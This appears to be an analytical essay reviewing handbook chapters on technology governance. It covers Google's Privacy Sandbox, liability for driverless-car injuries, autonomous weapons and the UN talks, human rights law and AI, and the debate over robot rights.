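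Google launched the Privacy Sandbox in August 2019 to replace this kind of tracking in its Chrome browser. It mainly aimed to move the sensitive work from advertisers' servers into the browser, which would release only limited or deliberately inexact information. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes ten features that reached general use, including these four.

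| Feature | How it works or worked | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | The browser sorted visited sites into broad interests and passed a few to advertisers, with an occasional random one | Retired |
| Protected Audience | The browser stored groups of products or sites a user had looked at, and ran the advertising auction itself | Retired |
| Attribution Reporting | The browser matched advertisements to later purchases and sent reports with added noise | Retired |
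| CHIPS (partitioned cookies) | Each third party gets a separate cookie store on every site, so it can't link visits between sites | Kept |

Google makes the Chrome browser and also sells advertising, so even a small technical setting can affect its rivals. For example, a very coarse list of interests in Topics would protect privacy but hurt a small advertising firm more than Google, which already knows what people search for. Beugin and McDaniel (2026) point out in *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* that Google also often shipped features without agreement from other browser makers.

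*On the governance of privacy-preserving systems for the web* (Olejnik, 2023) proposes a governance structure modelled on those of existing web standards. According to the abstract, it could be linked to EU enforcement through the GDPR for privacy and the then-proposed Digital Services Act for competition. The choice of the Digital Services Act looks odd now because the EU put its competition rules for large platforms in a companion law, the Digital Markets Act.

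Olejnik (2024) gave more detail a year later in *Additional details on Privacy Sandbox Governance structure ideas*, submitted to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which had been investigating the project since 2021. Under the existing arrangement, Google decided, the authority watched and others commented on a web forum. Olejnik argued that this arrangement had come about by accident and could not last. A powerful company could push its own feature through in two months and stall other proposals for years.

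The new body would have five to nine members, and never more than 11, who would act as individuals even if a company employed them. Nobody with ties to Google in the past five years could chair it. Members would discuss technical details and settings, publish the reasons for each decision and usually decide by consensus, with a simple majority for less important matters. Funding was the difficult part, and Olejnik suggested membership fees from many sources so that no single payer could dominate.

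In January 2020, Google promised to phase out third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the phase-out several times and abandoned it in July 2024. On 17 October 2025 it announced that it would retire most of the new features, and the UK authority released Google from its commitments the same month. Two studies of the project give different dates for the final removal, July and August 2026.

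Both studies found that use had stalled before the announcement and that ordinary third-party cookies remained more common than partitioned ones. Grib and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months. Most features had only a handful of users, whose activity kept falling. The one exception was partitioned cookies, which 50% of sites used, but 75% still used ordinary third-party cookies. Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026), in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*, looked at 13 features over seven years and found only five on more than 11.7% of page loads. Partitioned cookies appeared on about 34.5% of page loads but made up only 6.7% of third-party cookies on average. The 50% and 34.5% figures differ partly because the first is a share of popular sites and the second is a share of the pages people open.

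The governance body that Olejnik proposes in *Governance of privacy-preserving digital advertising systems* would probably not have saved Google's Privacy Sandbox. It was to be "less about strict feature approval or disapproval" than about priorities and consensus, so Google would still have decided whether to remove third-party cookies. Advertisers had little reason to rebuild their systems while the old ones worked. Olejnik had observed in a blog post that earlier academic designs failed because nobody backed them. The Sandbox had a powerful backer in Google, but it ended when Google changed its mind.

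Later findings better support the narrower point about shared control. Of the 13 features that Beugin and colleagues studied, partitioned cookies are the only one that Firefox and Safari also adopted, and Grib and colleagues found no other feature in wide use. Public criticism also had some effect without a formal body, since Olejnik credits it with ending FLoC, the forerunner of Topics. A future project of this kind would need both a similar body and a regulator able to hold the company to its deadline.

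### Who pays when a driverless car hits a pedestrian?

All these rules are meant to prevent harm. In chapter 15, *Challenges posed by autonomous systems to liability regimes*, Nynke Vellinga (2023) asks what happens when they fail, and judges the options by whether they compensate victims and prevent damage. A hypothetical case helps explain the conclusions given in the abstract. A driverless car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and causes an injury that costs €200,000 in treatment and lost wages.

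Making the car itself a legal person would let the pedestrian sue it, but the car owns nothing. Somebody would have to give it money or insurance, and the law could require that without making it a person. Legal personhood may even weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, because a court judgment can't deter a car and the manufacturer might avoid liability, much as a company's owners can when their liability is limited. Whether machines should have rights for other reasons is a separate question.

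Under fault liability, the pedestrian must show that somebody was careless. The passenger was reading, which such a car is supposed to allow. The manufacturer may have tested the car as well as could reasonably be expected, and even if it did not, the proof is in software and driving records that it controls. The pedestrian could easily go uncompensated, although nobody doubts that the car caused the injury. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, likewise regard autonomy and unpredictability as a challenge for existing liability law.

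Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Vellinga thinks it could both compensate victims and encourage prevention. Suppose the manufacturer could avoid 20 such injuries, with €4 million in compensation, by spending €3 million on better sensors. If it must pay for every injury, the sensors are cheaper. If it pays only when a victim proves fault, and half can't, it expects to pay €2 million and saves money by leaving the cars as they are. The incentive works best when the manufacturer pays. Many European countries already make a vehicle's keeper strictly liable, which gets the pedestrian compensated, but the keeper can't rewrite the software. The manufacturer would have the incentive to prevent injuries only if the keeper's insurer recovered the money from it.

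The usual worry is that such a duty discourages innovation. Vellinga suggests that defences could reduce this effect, such as the development risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product. If the shadow problem was truly undiscoverable, testing could not have prevented the injury, so the defence does little to weaken prevention. But it leaves the person injured on the crossing to bear the loss instead of the company that profits from the car. It could also reward manufacturers for not funding research that would reveal new dangers.

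Insurance or a compensation fund can fill that gap, and pay sooner than a lawsuit would. How well it prevents accidents depends on who contributes. If premiums rise with a model's accident record, its manufacturer or owners have a reason to make accidents less likely. A flat levy on every car doesn't give them that reason, because it charges safe and dangerous cars the same amount. This pedestrian would probably be best served by strict liability with compulsory insurance, and a fund for cases that a defence excludes.

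EU law has moved partly in this direction. The 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The pedestrian must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. This duty is narrower than paying for every accident, because a car that hit someone in a situation no reasonable design could have handled may not have been defective.

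The directive keeps the development risk defence but changes it for software. The defence now depends on what was known for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for instance through updates, and not only at the time of sale. A company that learns about the shadow problem a year after the sale and sends out no correction would find the defence hard to use. Member states may also exclude the defence, within limits.

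The Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A pedestrian who blames the operator of a robotaxi fleet for poor maintenance, rather than the manufacturer for a defect, therefore still depends on national law. That law may be enough in a country that makes the vehicle's keeper strictly liable, but other AI systems are often not covered by such a rule, so their victims must prove fault.

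## What does it say about war, economic power and rights?

In chapter 16, Taís Fernanda Blauth, who studied the law and ethics of military AI at Groningen, discusses who should answer for an attack by a machine. Rules on compensation do little to settle this, because a weapon that kills someone, unlike a driverless car that injures a pedestrian, may be working exactly as its makers intended.

### Who decides to fire?

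Since 2012, the US government has defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has used nearly the same definition since 2021, according to Enemark's submission to the UK Parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*. The British government preferred a stricter definition that required a system to understand "higher-level intent" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Hardly any weapon can do that, so a government with such a definition could support a ban without giving anything up.

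Military writers usually distinguish three levels of human control. Suppose a drone's software identifies a truck as a rocket launcher. With a human "in the loop", the drone waits until an operator approves the attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless the operator stops it in time, so the attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted. With the human "out of the loop", the drone attacks on its own and the operator learns about it afterwards.

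In *Navigating the Minefield*, a 2025 paper for the Army War College, US Army colonel Bell finds this division inadequate and proposes controls that become stricter as autonomy increases. An operator who has two seconds to approve an attack is in the loop but has little control, so the debate turned to *meaningful* human control. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the British campaign group Article 36 did most to spread the idea. For Bell, such control requires awareness of the situation, a system whose behaviour people can interpret, the ability to intervene and clear accountability.

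### Is meaningful human control enough?

Blauth (2023) writes in the abstract of her chapter, *Autonomous Weapons Systems in warfare*, that military AI has benefits as well as risks, and that she examines it from legal, political, technological and operational perspectives. Among the benefits that supporters claim, *Humanity in War* mentions savings on scarce soldiers and ammunition, and decisions that are supposedly faster and more rational than a person's. The table sorts common risks from the wider debate under Blauth's four perspectives.

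| Perspective | Risk | Would human control help? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The weapon hits civilians, or harms too many of them for the military gain | Yes, if the operator can see the target and has time to judge |
| Legal | Nobody is responsible for an unlawful attack | Yes, if someone had the knowledge and authority to stop it |
| Technological | The software behaves unpredictably outside its test conditions | Partly, because an operator can stop only the errors that are visible |
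| Operational | Jamming cuts the radio link | Only if the weapon holds its fire without the link |
| Operational | Operators approve whatever the software suggests | No, since this is how control becomes a formality |
| Political | Leaders go to war more readily because fewer of their own soldiers die | No |
| Political | Rivals race to build such weapons, and armed groups obtain them | Very little |

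The operational risks grow with the number of drones each operator supervises. If one operator supervises 60 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has to judge one target every ten seconds. At that rate, the operator can exercise almost no judgement, even though there is still a human in the loop. The technological risks make this worse, because the operator may be unable to tell why the software chose a target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists such opacity among the problems that older governance models, designed for weapons that follow fixed rules, do not cover.

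Blauth's abstract does not answer the question in her title. She returned to it in her doctoral thesis, which also covers the human rights responsibilities of companies that develop military AI, according to University of Groningen's *PhD ceremony Taís Fernanda Blauth* (2025). The headline of a University of Groningen interview with her, *Autonomous weapons lower threshold to war* (2024), suggests the answer is no. A government that risks no soldiers may face less opposition at home when it starts a war, even if every shot is perfectly controlled.

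Blauth also doubted a ban, asking "how can something that may already exist, be banned?" She was referring to the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone whose remains turned up in Libya in 2020 and which UN researchers suspect could fire at rebel groups autonomously. But states have banned weapons they already had. Anti-personnel landmines were common in 1997, when most countries agreed to a treaty against them.

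Supporters of meaningful human control can accept the last two rows of the table and still consider the principle indispensable. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human operator three jobs. The operator must be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, be someone a court can hold responsible, and make the moral decision to use force. No technical standard can do the second or third job. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, likewise maintains in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

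Bell's support for the principle is more surprising, because he writes as a serving officer and accepts that it could put an army at a disadvantage. He points out that treaties between the world wars were meant to make submarines spare merchant crews, but the United States, which had promoted those rules, waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Bell concludes that vague principles can't restrain an important new weapon. His example also shows that fairly specific rules can fail once a country is fighting for something it considers vital.

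It is probably better to combine human control with outright prohibitions. The ICRC (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. This would remove the hardest judgements, such as whether a man with a rifle is surrendering. Human control would then only need to cover weapons that target tanks, missiles and radar stations.

### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument. By December 2025 the draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), prohibited using such weapons to attack civilians and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to an ICRC working paper (2026), a later draft from 2026 also prohibited weapons whose effects nobody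 could anticipate and limit as the law requires, and set requirements for reliability and explainability.

The experts' chair told a United Nations committee that they had adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. It was a small step, and Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the words about human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

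In November, Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules for AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account of the drafting is detailed. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and an hour and a half later they had been removed.

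On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It is still undecided whether that instrument will bind anyone. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even that assessment seems too favourable, since the seven countries had asked for negotiations and got two more years of discussion, after which any member can still refuse.

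Supporters of a treaty could now turn to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In the autumn, 163 states supported a resolution on the subject there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The landmine treaty took a similar route after talks under the same convention disappointed its supporters, but Russia and the United States never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out two of the countries that most need restraining, though it might still make such weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

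### What theories of international relations would predict

In chapter 6, Amelia Hadfield and Alex Leveringhaus connect autonomous weapons with international relations theory. The field's three best-known schools would all have predicted difficulty in the Geneva talks, but for different reasons.

Realists assume that states have no higher authority to protect them and so care most about relative power. In their view, a state that leads in military AI won't give up its lead, and a state that is behind won't trust its rivals to stop. Realists would therefore expect an arms race and, at most, rules that don't require the strongest countries to give anything up.

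Liberal institutionalists think that rivals can cooperate if an agreement benefits both and each can check that the other complies. Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update could let the same drone attack without an operator's approval. Liberal institutionalists would look for better ways to verify compliance, such as secure records of who approved each attack.

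Constructivists pay more attention to what states come to regard as normal. A taboo could grow around machines that kill, as one did around poison gas, but habits can also weaken a standard. In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that warfare which compromises human control gradually becomes accepted. Bode and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese, Russian and American practice, and warn that without agreed law such practice will keep setting the norms. On this view, two years of delay do damage because armies are meanwhile establishing what counts as enough control.

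November's result doesn't show which school is right, since each can explain it. The schools disagree about what would change it: a shift in the balance of power, a workable inspection method, or public revulsion at a particular attack. Public revulsion is hard to plan for, but it may be the only one of the three that a small country or a campaign group can influence.

### Technology and power in the world economy

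Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn discusses markets in chapter 7. His field, international political economy, studies how states and markets shape each other. Two well-known cases from finance show how technology can affect power and stability.

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between banks around the world. It began as a convenience, but once nearly every large bank relied on it, governments with influence over it could see who was paying whom and could have a country's banks cut off, as happened to Iran in 2012. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". The network could become a weapon without being designed as one because leaving it was so expensive.

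New technology may also help the weaker side escape control. Many supporters of Bitcoin hoped it would let people make payments that no bank or government could block. *Bitcoin and Beyond* (2018), edited by Campbell-Verduyn, is about such ambitions. In practice, most users buy and sell through a few large exchanges, which governments can regulate, so control has mostly shifted to those exchanges rather than disappeared.

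Automated trading can destabilise markets without concentrating power. On 6 May 2010, it helped send US share prices down steeply and back up within about half an hour. Many of the programs did what their owners wanted, but they reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Nobody gained lasting power from the crash, so a regulator looking only for a dominant firm would have missed the danger.

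### What human rights law already requires

Banks and weapons makers answer mainly to states, and human rights law also works through states. Governments must not violate rights themselves and must protect people from violations by others, according to the scholarship Grabina (2023) summarizes in *International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence, and the Challenge for the Pondering State*. In chapter 8 of the handbook, Elizabeth Coombs and Halefom Abraha apply this law to AI and gender.

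Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. The software isn't told which applicants are women, but it has learned from past hiring to mark down gaps in employment, so it rejects many mothers. The UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women covers this case surprisingly well. It defines discrimination by "effect or purpose", so an applicant need not show that anyone meant to exclude her. It also obliges states to act against discrimination by any "person, organization or enterprise", which includes the employer.

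Regional treaties add to this. Africa's Maputo Protocol requires states to fight discrimination against women through law and to promote equal access to work. The Americas' Belém do Pará convention and Europe's Istanbul Convention deal with violence against women, so they are relevant to online stalking and faked sexual images.

The prohibition in these treaties is adequate, but the rejected applicant's remedies are weak. The treaties bind her government, not the company. She can complain to the UN committee only if her country has accepted that procedure, usually after trying its courts first, and the committee's findings are not binding. A breach is also very difficult to find and prove. She has to know that the software ranked her low because of her employment gap, and no treaty from 1979 requires an employer to test its software or tell her the result.

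Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, is also concerned with co-optation and regulatory arbitrage. Co-optation occurs when a company adopts the language of rights but changes little else, much as Taylor fears with "responsible" AI. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a company moves to a country with weaker rules. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, want a comprehensive framework under international law, which might reduce regulatory arbitrage if enough countries joined.

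The closest thing to such a framework is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it the day it opened for signature that September. The convention expressly requires measures to ensure that AI respects gender equality, and it calls for remedies and for information that lets people challenge decisions.

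The convention places weaker obligations on companies than on public authorities. Each country may either apply the convention's obligations to private firms or address the risks by other means, so the applicant's protection would depend on where she lives. The convention also excludes national defence, including the weapons in Blauth's chapter. It enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and it did not yet have them in mid-2025.

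### Can a machine have rights?

In chapter 14, on human rights law, Gellers and Gunkel first consider AI as a threat to people's rights, then ask whether technological entities should have rights of their own. The abstract outlines the chapter, but much of the reasoning for the second half is in two earlier books, Gunkel's *Robot Rights* (2018) and Gellers's *Rights for Robots* (2020).

The argument about human rights has three steps:

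1. States must protect human rights even when a private company causes the harm.
2. AI affects these rights in less obvious ways than most of the literature notices.
3. Governments should therefore check AI against the whole range of human rights, not only the familiar ones.

The second step matters most, because AI can affect rights beyond privacy and non-discrimination, where a lawyer would probably begin. A bad machine translation can deprive an asylum seeker of a fair hearing, and software that schedules shifts at short notice can make it hard for a worker to attend a union meeting. Human rights law suits these cases better than data protection law does, because it starts from what happens to the person rather than how someone handled the data. But enforcing it runs into the same problem as in the applicant's case.

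The argument for extending rights is more controversial. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. The holder of a right need not be human. Companies have legal rights, and New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017.
2. Rights don't come as a single package. Following the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, lawyers separate claims, powers, privileges and immunities, and an entity may have one without the others.
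3. Consciousness is a poor test for who deserves rights, because nobody can observe another being's experience directly.
4. How people live with and respond to an entity is a better guide, and some people already treat certain robots as more than tools.
5. The law should therefore be open to rights for some technological entities.

The first two steps describe the law soundly. The third doesn't prove enough. Doctors can't observe a newborn's pain directly either, but they infer it from behaviour and physiology, and they would be wrong to decide that pain is irrelevant because it is hard to measure. The fourth has a practical weakness, because if attachment to a product counts towards rights, a company such as a toy maker can create the evidence by designing its products to be lovable.

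Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale reject the idea of robot rights in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They also think the debate distracts from the harm that AI does to people now, especially the most marginalised, and that limiting machines is more urgent than giving them rights. In their legal argument, they compare robot rights with corporate rights, which they think have strengthened capital against workers, consumers and voters. They fear that rights for machines would similarly shield the companies behind them.

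Gunkel's book already contains a partial reply. A robot's right need not be a human right, or resemble one, so someone can favour a narrow protection, such as a rule against vandalising delivery robots, without thinking that a robot is a person or should vote. The recommendations in his chapter with Gellers also don't require choosing between people and machines, since they are meant to protect "human and nonhuman entities alike".

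This is a better answer to the charge that the idea is confused than to the fear about companies. Two official guardians speak for the Whanganui River, one chosen by the local Māori and one by the government. A robot's maker would be the obvious candidate to speak for the robot, and could use even a narrow right for its own benefit. If a chatbot had a claim against deletion, its maker might cite that claim when a regulator ordered a dangerous model withdrawn. Supporters of such rights would need to say who may exercise them and make sure that none reduces the company's own duties. The rule against vandalism meets these conditions, but property law already provides it.

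Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against legal personhood for AI. All three laws also exclude things other than machines. Utah's covers animals, plants, land and bodies of water, so a river there can't have the legal status that the Whanganui has. Utah's legislators denied personhood to both rivers and AI, whereas Gellers used environmental law to argue that if a river can have rights, a robot might too.
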